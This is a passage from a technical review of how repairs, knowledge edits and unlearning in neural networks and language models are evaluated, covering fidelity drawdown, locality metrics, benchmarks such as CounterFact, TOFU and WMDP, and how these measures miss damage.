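| CARE | 95.8% | 13.4% |
| REASSURE | 100% | 85.1% |
| Provable Repair | 100% | 88.8% |

Four of the five methods have perfect efficacy, but they differ in fidelity drawdown. A changed answer may be an improvement, but very low agreement is still strong evidence of damage because only answers that were wrong to begin with can improve, as in the earlier example with 1,000 inputs. If each input has one right answer and the original networks were wrong on 10% of them, Provable Repair must have broken at least 78.8% of the answers. At the same error rate, every change ART made could have been an improvement, so its 5.2% drawdown doesn't show whether it did any harm.

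Sotoudeh and Thakur reported zero drawdown for Provable Repair, but in a later test it changed 94.9% of the answers of N₂,₉, a network that appears in both studies. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the repairs targeted different properties and the tests used different inputs and measures. They do show that zero drawdown on one set is weak evidence about the rest of the input space.

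PatchPro's zero mostly follows from its design. The method leaves the original network intact and adds a patch's output when an indicator detects an input inside the specified region. If the patch is off everywhere else, the original and repaired networks must agree there, so the test confirms only that the indicator works.

### What a proof covers

A proof covers only the region in the specification, so a network that has undergone "provable repair" may still violate the property its developer cares about. Sotoudeh and Thakur proved that their repaired network was correct on ten flat slices of a five-dimensional region, but 290 violations remained elsewhere in that region.

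Covering a full region takes a lot of computation. According to Yang and colleagues, a network with n units of this type can require tracking up to 2ⁿ sets of outputs. Their ACAS Xu networks have 300 units, and they keep the calculation manageable by discarding parts of the region that a quicker, rougher check shows to be safe. For larger image classifiers, Chi and colleagues repair only the later layers and estimate from sampled attacks which signals reach them. They acknowledge that the repair then no longer comes with a proof.

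A proof also doesn't show that the specification is right. The networks that Yang and colleagues repaired give the advisory with the highest score. One of the properties requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying in almost the opposite direction. Taken literally, this allows the network to advise "clear of conflict" just before a collision. This may be only an error in the write-up, but a verifier given the mistaken rule would still certify a network that satisfied it.

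Specifications can also come from the faulty network itself. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that infers rules from a network's internal activations, and a repair method called NNrepair uses such rules as its oracle. This avoids writing a specification by hand, but the rules may carry over the network's mistakes.

Some methods offer a partial answer to the problem of what happens outside the region. Fu and Li prove two statements about REASSURE, provided that the patch switches off steeply enough at its edges:

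1. In any linear region that doesn't touch the patched region, the output stays exactly the same.
2. Any neighbouring region that satisfied the specification before the repair still satisfies it afterwards.

These guarantees apply to untested inputs, and no drawdown set can provide that. However, the first guarantee also preserves every other fault in the network, and the second protects only behaviour that the specification covers.

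A repair local enough to leave other behaviour unchanged may also generalise poorly, missing most other cases of the same fault. Chi and colleagues used REASSURE to repair digit classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. REASSURE caused no drawdown in any run that finished. But in 27 of the 30 settings where it finished, the repaired networks correctly classified fewer than 15% of new adversarial examples generated close to the repaired ones.

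The guarantee is weaker for large inputs. For photographs, Fu and Li attach the patch to a late layer, so it is local in the network's internal signals but not necessarily in the images. After they repaired the network on 50 photographs, its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 83.1% to 81.3%. With Provable Repair, it fell to 68.9%.

Chi and colleagues measured a fidelity drawdown of 85.1% for REASSURE on ACAS Xu, which is hard to reconcile with the method's locality theorem. The edges of the patches may not have been steep enough in that experiment, so the corrections spread far beyond the faulty regions. Evaluators should measure agreement with the faulty network even when a method comes with a locality proof, because the proof assumes settings that a particular run may not meet.

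### How repair papers support "negligible"

Yang and colleagues report that their framework repaired every network "with negligible performance degradation". In the first of two experiments, they trained 45 collision-avoidance networks, found that 11 were unsafe, and repaired all 11. Accuracy rose in ten and fell in one, with changes ranging from −0.31 to +2.25 percentage points. Repairing one property never broke another, probably because the properties covered regions that were far apart. This is good evidence that the repairs preserved average accuracy, although an average can hide losses on one of the five advisories.

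The second experiment used a simulated rocket that had to land on a moving barge. Yang and colleagues repaired three unsafe controllers five times each and measured performance as the average reward over 1,000 landing attempts. All 15 repairs met the safety properties, although fixing one property sometimes broke the other during the repair. Reward rose in 11 repairs and fell in four, by 0.1%, 3.3%, 8.4% and 16.5%, losses that Yang and colleagues describe as "trivial".

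A 16.5% loss in average reward is hard to call trivial, because the average doesn't show whether the repaired controller crashed the rocket more often or only landed it less smoothly. The outcome also depended heavily on chance. Five repairs of the same controller produced changes ranging from −16.5% to +8.5%, so a single repair would have been a poor guide to the method.

The procedure kept training until accuracy was at least 93% in the first experiment and the loss of reward was no more than 20% in the second, so any successful repair had to pass the performance test. Setting a limit in advance is good practice, but meeting a 20% limit doesn't by itself justify calling the loss "negligible".

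The more recent *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word "negligible", but with less support. Its repair method leaves the weights alone and adjusts the signals of selected units while the network runs, to make the network respond to adversarial examples more as it does to ordinary inputs. The paper reports large gains in accuracy under attack, "often with negligible impact on benign performance", where "benign" means on inputs that nobody has tampered with. It offers no proof and doesn't define how large a loss would still count as negligible.

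On a digit classifier, the six versions of the repair (one for each type of attack) reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 points. On a larger image classifier, Ben Hmida and colleagues' results show ordinary accuracy falling from 87.94% to between 84.46% and 86.04%, a loss of 1.9 to 3.5 points. Five of the six versions lost more than 2 points, although the paper's text puts the loss at 1–2%.

Their method for choosing adjustments helps explain these losses. It adds the change in ordinary accuracy to the average gain under attack, and keeps any adjustment whose total is positive. An adjustment that lowered ordinary accuracy by 5 points would pass if it raised average accuracy under attack by 6. This gives both kinds of accuracy equal weight, even though a deployed model may rarely face an attack.

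Adjusting only the first layer of a malware detector raised its accuracy under attack from 0.05% to 77.16% but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 94.88% to 90.03%. Ben Hmida and colleagues call that loss "minimal", and adjusting the other layers as well reduced it to 0.3 points. With only the first layer adjusted, the detector would make more mistakes overall than the original unless at least 6% of the files it scanned were attacks.

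## Knowledge editing: testing that unrelated facts stay the same

Nobody has a formal specification of everything a language model should know, so researchers judge an edit by asking the edited model questions. Suppose a model states that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and its developer edits it to answer "Canberra". There are four standard tests:

| Test | Example prompt | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
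| Reliability | "The capital of Australia is" (the prompt used for the edit) | Canberra |
| Generality | "Which city is Australia's seat of government?" | Canberra |
| Portability | "Which lake is at the centre of Australia's capital?" | Lake Burley Griffin |
| Locality | "The capital of Canada is" | The same answer as before the edit |

Reliability is another name for efficacy. Generality and portability both measure how well the fix generalises, but portability is a harder test because the model has to combine the new fact with another one. Only locality measures whether the fix changed unrelated facts.

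### What the locality score checks

Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Editing the Mind of Giants*, write f₀ for the original model and fₑ for the edited one. They take a set L of questions x that are unrelated to the edit, each paired with the answer y that the original model gave. The score is the share of these answers that stay the same:

Locality = average over (x, y) in L of 1{fₑ(x) = y}

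The term 1{…} equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The unrepaired model is therefore the reference, mistakes included.

The formula uses only the top answer to each question. Suppose the original model gave Ottawa a 90% probability, Toronto 8% and Canberra 2%, and the edited model gives them 50%, 5% and 45%. Locality is still perfect because Ottawa is still the top answer, but a chatbot that picks answers at random with these probabilities would now say "Canberra" almost half the time. Researchers still score locality by the top answer alone, as *MuEdit* (2026) does.

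The result also depends on which questions the evaluator chooses. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model, and tested each edit on nearby subjects that share the old answer. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and one of its test prompts is about Montesquieu's native language. The edited model passes if it finds "French" more probable than "English", so the test would not detect a jump in the probability of "Italian".

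### Comparing whole distributions

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a test can miss errors that appear when the prompt mentions the edited subject. The researchers used ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of a single layer, to make a small GPT-2 model place the Louvre in Rome. After a mention of the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" and gave higher scores to words related to Rome, such as "Vatican".

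They therefore changed the test in two ways. They put the edited statement in front of each unrelated prompt, and they compared the full distributions over the next word using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/P*(w))

Here P(w) is the probability that the original model gives to word w, P*(w) is the edited model's probability, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. In the Canadian example it is about 0.50, even though both models have the same top answer.

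The table gives their results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. FT-L is simple fine-tuning of one layer, and MEMIT extends ROME to several layers.

| Model | Prompts passed, usual test | Prompts passed, edit in front | KL, usual test (millionths) | KL, edit in front (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% | – | – |
| FT-L | 79% | 54% | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 3.5 | 18 |
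| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 0.9 | 9.9 |

The unedited model also lost 20 points when the statement came first, so the longer prompt causes some of the errors by itself. But ROME lost 46 points and MEMIT lost 42, while FT-L lost only 25. FT-L therefore looked best on the new test, although MEMIT had looked best on the usual one.

KL divergence can be computed without knowing the right answers, so it is easy to use, but it has no natural threshold above which a change counts as damage.

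### Other facts about the same subject

A question about Canada is an easy test for an edit about Australia. Hsueh and colleagues describe three harder tests that other researchers proposed in 2023. The first checks other attributes of the edited subject, such as Australia's largest city, which should still be Sydney. The second places the edited fact before an unrelated question as a distraction, much as Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues did. The third checks performance on entirely different tasks.

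Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, used the same-subject test in their benchmark, HalluEditBench. They wanted to test edits on real mistakes, because existing datasets didn't check whether the model was wrong before editing. Before any editing, Llama2-7B correctly answered between 37% and 61% of the questions in three popular datasets.

To build the benchmark, they turned facts from the database Wikidata into questions with a single right answer, put them to three language models, and kept the ones each model got wrong. They sampled about 2,000 mistakes per model, across 26 topics, and tried seven editing methods on them. To test locality, they asked other questions about the same subject and counted how many answers stayed the same after the edit. For instance, if the edit corrected the name of OpenAI's chief scientist, they asked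 who its chief executive was.

Five of the seven methods changed more than 60% of these answers on both Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. That is far more than correcting a single fact should change, though it isn't a direct measure of damage, because some of the changed answers may have been wrong before.

The benchmark also showed that neither efficacy nor a test on another model is a good guide to locality:

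- **Efficacy and locality.** Huang and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between them. GRACE, which stores corrections outside the model's weights, generally had the highest efficacy but had the lowest locality on Llama2-7B. A fine-tuning method called FT-M had the highest locality on both Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B despite low efficacy. Seven methods are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, though.
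- **Rankings across models.** LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, ranked second for locality on Llama2-7B and sixth on Mistral-7B. GRACE went from last to third.

### A single edit can break the whole model

Zhang and colleagues concluded that current knowledge editing methods update facts "with minimal disruptions to the model's cognitive capabilities". That is true of most single edits, but *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that one edit can occasionally destroy a model's ability to write coherent text.

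They detected this with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token, so higher is worse. Running full benchmarks after thousands of separate edits would have taken too long, so they proceeded in stages:

1. They used ROME to apply each CounterFact edit separately to a fresh copy of GPT-J.
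2. They measured each edited model's perplexity on just 50 sentences. Most models were normal, but a few had extremely high values.
3. They ran the 30 worst models on three standard benchmarks, where performance had dropped sharply. One of these models produced only meaningless text.
4. They checked the shortcut by creating models at 23 levels of perplexity, and found that benchmark performance generally fell as perplexity rose.

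They then counted any model with a perplexity above 1,000 as collapsed. By this standard, single ROME edits from CounterFact caused 85 collapses in GPT-J, 77 in GPT-2-XL and 21 in Llama2-7B. Less than 1% of the edits caused a collapse, so the collapses barely affect average scores. In the worst case, GPT-J's perplexity rose from 50 to 184,391, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 61% to zero.

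Locality failed to identify the broken models. Two edits to GPT-2-XL gave these results:

| Edit | Locality | Perplexity | Accuracy on PIQA, where guessing scores 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the product Motion, from Apple to Microsoft | 1 | 6,275 | 54.6% |
| Headquarters of Vanderbilt University, from Nashville to Toronto | 0 | 68 | 70.8% |

The original model had a perplexity of 68 and a PIQA accuracy of 70.8%. The first edit left the model close to guessing but received a perfect locality score, while the second received a locality score of zero despite leaving these abilities intact.

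The choice of edits also matters. For the two GPT models, most of the dangerous edits had a single common word as their subject, at the start of the prompt. Yang and colleagues collected 107 edits that had each caused a collapse in at least one model and applied them one after another. Nearly every combination of method and model collapsed within 60 edits. By contrast, Llama2-7B performed almost as well as before after 107 ordinary edits with ROME, so an evaluator who tested only those would have concluded that ROME was safe.

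Perplexity can also miss serious damage. After 107 ordinary edits with MEMIT, Llama2-7B had a perplexity of about 100, well below the threshold for collapse. But its score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, had fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%. Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity only for detecting drastic changes.

Researchers now often run general-ability benchmarks too. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) test edited models on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and on the maths problems in GSM8K. They report that their method preserved these abilities through 3,000 edits, while the other methods they tested deteriorated and eventually collapsed. These benchmarks are still fixed lists of questions, whereas a later section describes an open-ended comparison of a model before and after ten edits.

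### Editing under realistic conditions

Even the basic measure of success can be misleading. Papers had reported that editing worked about 96% of the time, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on questions that a Llama 2 model had answered wrongly and found an average success rate of 38.5%.

The QAEdit benchmark has 19,249 questions from three popular question-answering datasets. These new questions explain little of the drop in reliability under realistic scoring. With the usual scoring, average reliability across three models was 95.6% on both QAEdit and an older dataset called ZsRE. With realistic scoring, it fell to 38.9% on QAEdit and 43.8% on ZsRE.

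The usual scoring helps the model in two ways that real users can't. The first is teacher forcing, in which the evaluator gives the model the correct answer so far and asks only for the next token, so an early mistake can't affect the rest. The evaluator also cuts the reply off at the length of the correct answer. The usual scoring would therefore give a perfect score to one edited model that answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name.

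To isolate the effect of the cut-off, Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8B generate its own answers to 3,000 questions and used another language model to judge them:

| Method | Correct when cut to the right length | Correct when the model stops by itself |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 20% |
| ROME | 95% | 48% |
| MEMIT | 89% | 46% |
| GRACE | 99% | 30% |
| WISE | 70% | 5% |

The same kind of scoring inflates locality. After 1,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B with WISE, which stores new knowledge in an added memory, locality was 74% with the usual scoring and 10% with realistic scoring.

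Across all methods and models, only 9.3% of the 1,000 edits worked, and average locality was 21.3%. GRACE inflated the locality average by scoring 100% on every model while making only about 2% of the requested corrections. Without GRACE, the average would be about 4%.

### Measuring changes around the edited answer

The edited prompt itself is a difficult place to look for side effects, because the model's output there is supposed to change. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, deal with this by leaving out the target answer and comparing the rest. If p(a) is the probability of the target answer a, the non-target distribution gives every other answer v the probability

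q(v) = p(v)/(1 − p(a))

Suppose the model first gives Sydney 60%, Melbourne 30% and Canberra 10%. If an edit raises Canberra to 91% and leaves Sydney with 6% and Melbourne with 3%, the non-target distribution hasn't changed, because Sydney is still twice as likely as Melbourne. If Sydney instead gets 1% and Melbourne 8%, the edit is equally successful, but the KL divergence between the old and new non-target distributions is about 0.87.

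KLOD is a fine-tuning method that penalises such shifts. Jeong and colleagues compared it with other methods after 3,000 CounterFact edits to a Llama 3 model. The general-ability score is an average over five benchmarks, and the unedited model scored 62.1%.

| Method | Reliability | Locality | General ability | Non-target KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraEdit | 35.9% | 6.4% | 60.8% | 4.65 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 1.9% | 41.9% | 8.97 |
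| OVERTONE | 99.8% | 1.8% | 42.5% | 8.68 |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 44.8% | 60.8% | 0.15 |

KLOD's low KL is unsurprising, since the method trains for it. Its higher locality is better evidence that unrelated facts stay the same, because locality is measured on separate prompts. But more than half of the answers that should have stayed the same still changed, and KLOD generalised less well to rephrased questions than LocFT-BF and OVERTONE did.

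The results for UltraEdit show why general-ability benchmarks can't replace locality tests. The general-ability score fell by only 1.3 points, while 94% of the answers on the locality test changed. The locality questions probably resemble the edits more closely than the benchmark questions do.

Preserving the non-target distribution also assumes that the old model's relative probabilities for the other answers are worth keeping. This is a reasonable default, but once a model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, there is no particular reason it should still rate Sydney twice as likely as Melbourne. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that measuring locality token by token may not capture broader changes in behaviour.

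### Which other facts should change?

All these tests assume that the evaluator can tell which facts are unrelated to the edit. RippleEdits, a benchmark of linked facts, uses explicit rules meant to separate related facts from unrelated ones. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates these rules with an edit that gives the musician Prince a different sibling. The model should then give a new answer about the profession of Prince's sibling, and name the new person as the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Facts that don't depend on the sibling should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes another criterion, that the model should keep other valid answers to the edited question. If Prince has several siblings, adding one shouldn't erase the rest.

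These rules work when one fact strictly implies another, but many facts are related without that strict implication. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling who has a different mother, the model could name a different mother for Prince, name a different mother for the sibling, or describe them as half-siblings. An evaluator has no obvious way to decide which answer is correct and which is an unintended side effect.

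Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that deciding which other facts an edit should change is part of an old philosophical problem about how a rational person should revise their beliefs. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Some facts only make others more or less likely. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. The right revision also depends on what the model already believes, which evaluators rarely check.

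The problem is worse for the false statements that most benchmarks insert, because nobody can look up what else would be true if, for example, the Louvre were in Rome. When an edit corrects a real mistake, the evaluator can check the linked facts against the true answers. This is another reason to test on real errors, as HalluEditBench and QAEdit do, although it doesn't help with questions whose answers nobody knows.

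To get a computable right answer, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and specified how some facts depend on others, so that a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. They generated a 204-million-token text about this world and trained a small language model on it from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same text by counting how often each fact appeared. For any edit, the Bayesian model gives the probability of a linked fact:

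p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school)

The sum covers all possible schools, and the edit changes p(school). So the Bayesian model can serve as a reference model, whose answer to every question about this world counts as correct.

Hase and colleagues tested 5,000 edits. In one, they changed the school of a woman called Grace Stone Coates, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new school but did not update the occupation. The table shows how often the model agreed with the Bayesian answer in cases like this one, where the edit should also change the linked fact:

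| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The linked fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same kinds of fact about other subjects | 91% and 98% | 90% and 98% |

A standard evaluation would have shown perfect reliability and almost no effect on other subjects. If the evaluator had put the question about Coates's occupation in the locality set, the answer "Hollywood producer" would even have counted as a success.

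The 1% figure is weak evidence about today's large models. The language model had only 83 million parameters, and Hase and colleagues note that it lacked some basic logical abilities and that a larger one might do better. They also used only one editing method and gave the Bayesian model the correct list of which facts depend on which. Nobody has that list for a model trained on ordinary text, so an evaluator should score linked facts separately from unrelated ones and leave out any fact whose correct answer is disputed.

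## Unlearning: retain sets and questions that mix forgotten and kept knowledge

An unlearning benchmark uses two lists of questions. The forget set covers what the model should no longer know, and the retain set covers unrelated knowledge it should keep. The evaluator hopes for a low score on the forget set and an unchanged score on the retain set. This works well only if every question clearly belongs on one list, but many real questions don't.

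### TOFU: invented authors and a retrained model

To avoid full retraining, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, taught models new information and then tried to remove part of it. They used GPT-4 to write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, and fine-tuned two small language models on all 4,000 pairs. Because the authors are invented, the models could learn about them only from this fine-tuning. An unlearning method must then remove what a model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them. For the reference model, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the remaining authors only, so they had to repeat just the last stage of training.

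They measure utility on three sets of questions at increasing distance from the forgotten authors: the other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. Each set gets three scores. One is the probability of the right answer, and another is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the right answer's words that the model's reply contains in the same order. The last comes from the truth ratio:

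R = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded right answer)

All probabilities are adjusted for length. The right answer is reworded because the model may have memorised the exact wording during fine-tuning. A low ratio means the model still favours the right answer.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores, so one very bad score lowers it sharply. If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.48.

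To measure forgetting, Maini and colleagues calculate the truth ratio for every question in the forget set, using both the unlearned model and the retrained one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value, which they call forget quality. A high value means the test did not detect a difference between the two models. For a Llama 2 model trained on all 200 authors, with none unlearned, forget quality was about 10⁻¹⁹.

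Forget quality does compare the model with a reference model, but the result depends on the number of questions. A forget set covering two authors has only 40 questions, compared with 400 for twenty authors, so the test is more likely to miss a gap of the same size when the set is small. A high p-value also doesn't prove that the models match.

None of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried worked well. With two authors to forget, the Llama model stayed useful, but its forget quality never exceeded 0.01. With more authors, some models reached high forget quality but became unusable. Gradient difference, one of the four methods, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. When it removed ten authors, ROUGE scores fell sharply for the other invented authors, less for real authors, and hardly at all for world facts, so a test of world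 facts alone would have missed most of the damage.

### WMDP: hazardous knowledge without a retrained model

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is meant to test the removal of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. An early version has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge or a component of it.

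WMDP has no retrained model, because hazardous knowledge doesn't correspond to an exact list of training documents. Forgetting counts as successful if accuracy falls to about 25%, the level of random guessing. The retain tests are MMLU and MT-Bench, which scores conversation.

Li and colleagues' own method, later named RMU, disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text while keeping its activations on ordinary Wikipedia text close to their original values. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, list its results on Zephyr-7B, a small chatbot:

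| Test | Before | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |

Overall MMLU accuracy fell by only one point, but accuracy on virology questions fell to the level of guessing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes too much. They had collected harmless biology text as retain data, but the method worked better with general Wikipedia text, because text on the same subject risked reteaching the model what it was supposed to forget. The method therefore had no examples of where hazardous virology ends and introductory virology begins. Without a retrained model for comparison, nobody can say how much virology knowledge a successful fix should leave.

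The forget score also needs careful interpretation. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, points out that WMDP measures whether a model can answer questions about hazards, not whether it can carry out harmful actions.

### Small changes that break the result

Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers. When the questions are separate, a method can score well merely by learning to tell the two kinds apart. To show this, they altered the benchmarks in small ways that an ordinary user might by accident.

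One test prompt combined a TOFU question about a forgotten author born in Kazakhstan with one about a kept author born in Ghana. The retrained model invented an answer to the first and answered the second correctly, which is how an unlearned model should behave. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused both. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions, let the whole prompt through, and the model answered both questions correctly, including the one it was supposed to withhold.

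Across many such pairs, the refusal method and ECO both scored much lower on the question about the kept author than when it was asked alone. Gradient ascent scored about the same either way, although its score on the question alone was already lower. The standard test misses this failure because each prompt contains only one kind of question, so a method can treat the whole prompt as forbidden or allowed without lowering its score.

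In the MMLU questions, Thaker and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text that WMDP provides for unlearning. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct. The right answer was still there, and the new option was usually absurd, so the questions should have become easier.

The original Zephyr model's accuracy generally held up on the altered questions, but the RMU model's fell by 28%, to nearly the level of guessing. A variant of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than guessing in every category. Ordinary MMLU questions didn't trigger the damage because they rarely contain words from the forget data. Testing the original model on the same altered questions was essential because it ruled out harder questions as the explanation.

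Thaker and colleagues also wrote a filter that looks for the full name of any forgotten author in the question or the model's answer, and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds one. The filter withheld every answer about the forgotten authors in the two smaller TOFU tasks and 99.7% of them in the largest, and it never blocked a question about a kept author. It did not change the model, which still retained all its information about the forgotten authors.

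The filter works because nearly every TOFU question or answer includes the author's full name. It failed only once, on an item that gave just the surname. The filter would not score well on TOFU's forget quality metric, because the truth ratio is undefined when every answer with the author's name has probability zero. But it would pass in the TOFU studies that check only whether the right answer appears, without a comparison to the retrained model.

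ECO showed a similar weakness on WMDP. The testing software puts a line naming the subject before each question, and many retain subjects have "college" in their names. ECO's classifier had learned to rely on that line. Without it, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

A filter may still be a good fix. Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier to detect WMDP questions. It cut biology accuracy to about 32%, nearly as low as RMU did, but left virology at 49%. They had to train it on half of the benchmark's questions, because a classifier trained on WMDP's forget documents did no better than chance on the questions. A developer would need realistic user questions to train such a filter, and different kinds of question to test whether it works.

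### How newer benchmarks responded

Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, turned the paired question into a score. They put a kept question and a forgotten question in one prompt, in both orders, and calculate

SEPS = max(K − F, 0)

where K is the average score on the kept questions and F is the average score on the forgotten ones. A model that answers everything scores close to zero, and so does a model that refuses everything. These are results for three methods that removed two TOFU authors, on a scale from 0 to 1:

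| Method | Utility, separate questions | Forgetting, separate questions | SEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO+GD (treats forgotten answers as bad examples) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| ME+GD (makes predictions on forgotten questions random) | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| IDK+AP (teaches the model to say it doesn't know) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.28 |

ME+GD looks excellent on separate questions but almost completely fails to distinguish the two kinds in the same prompt.

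Jeung and colleagues also tried prompts with two kept questions. Methods that teach refusal often failed the second question, even though the prompt contained nothing to forget. Part of the failure on mixed prompts therefore comes from training on one question at a time. When Jeung and colleagues trained a refusal method on mixed prompts instead, its SEPS score rose to 0.55, and it still separated the two kinds of question in prompts with up to eight questions. It did slightly worse than some other methods on questions asked separately.

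*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) extended both the paired questions and the swapped answers to other benchmarks. One test paired questions about Harry Potter, which the model should forget, with questions about other fiction. After gradient ascent, the model's answers to the kept questions had an overlap of 0.31 with the original model's answers when it got those questions alone, and 0.14 when it got them in pairs. The drop probably overstates the damage, because the original model might also answer more briefly when it gets two questions at once, and the paper doesn't give its score on the pairs.

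Hu and colleagues drew the swapped answers from a long list of terms instead of using "SARS-CoV-2" every time. RMU's MMLU accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the other methods changed little and some improved. They suggest that the other methods make forgotten terms seem unlikely, which helps the model rule out the new option. So the swap detects one kind of damage, and a method that passes this test may still fail on paired questions.

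Some questions don't belong on either list. Hu and colleagues give the example of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. This is an ordinary medical question, but Botox is botulinum toxin, which could also be used as a weapon. *Unlearning in LLMs*, a survey from January 2026, uses the same example to warn that sharply separated sets make unlearning look more successful than it is.

A document can also mix knowledge the model should forget with knowledge it should keep. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses five documents about 120 invented professors. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, in different styles, and each document has 12 more that appear nowhere else. To unlearn one document, the model should forget that document's wording and its 12 unique professors but keep the 60 shared ones. A model retrained on the other four documents serves as the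 reference. Most of the nine methods tested could remove the wording, but they often failed to remove the unique facts without damaging the shared ones.

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote a more detailed set of questions about real events. One task is to forget the 1986 Challenger disaster. They chose 25 facts and asked about each directly, in reverse (giving the fact and asking for the event), and indirectly, without naming the event. A fact counts as forgotten only if no version of the question reveals it.

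The retain questions resemble the forget set in different ways. Some cover other facts about the same space shuttle, Challenger, such as the year of its first flight. Others have the same form but a different subject, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. A third group uses the word "Challenger" in another sense, as in a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific.

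The table shows results for a small Llama 3.2 model after unlearning with an older dataset. The first two columns give the share of facts that the model still revealed, and the other columns give accuracy on questions it should still answer.

| Model | Revealed by direct questions | Revealed by any question | General knowledge | Same shuttle | Same form | Same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
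| Original | 92% | 100% | 86% | 44% | 36% | 70% |
| NPO | 16% | 96% | 85% | 16% | 26% | 58% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 84% | 0% | 34% | 56% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 16% | 64% | 0% | 6% | 42% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 87% | 0% | 36% | 70% |

After RMU, the model still revealed every fact it was meant to forget when asked in another way, and it could no longer answer any of the other questions about the shuttle. RMU would look like a near-perfect fix if tested only on direct questions and general knowledge. JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, did best on most of the tests but also erased everything the model knew about the shuttle.

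The training data contributed to the damage. When Peleg and colleagues trained with GradDiff (gradient difference) on examples from both sides of the boundary, the model's average accuracy across all retain questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model. The model trained with RMU still revealed every fact.

These benchmarks have not replaced the older format. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, a method paper from April 2026, still evaluates unlearning on WMDP by accuracy on WMDP's questions and on MMLU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, published in November 2026, reports forgetting and utility on TOFU's separate sets, although it also includes the retrained model.

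### Suppressed or removed?

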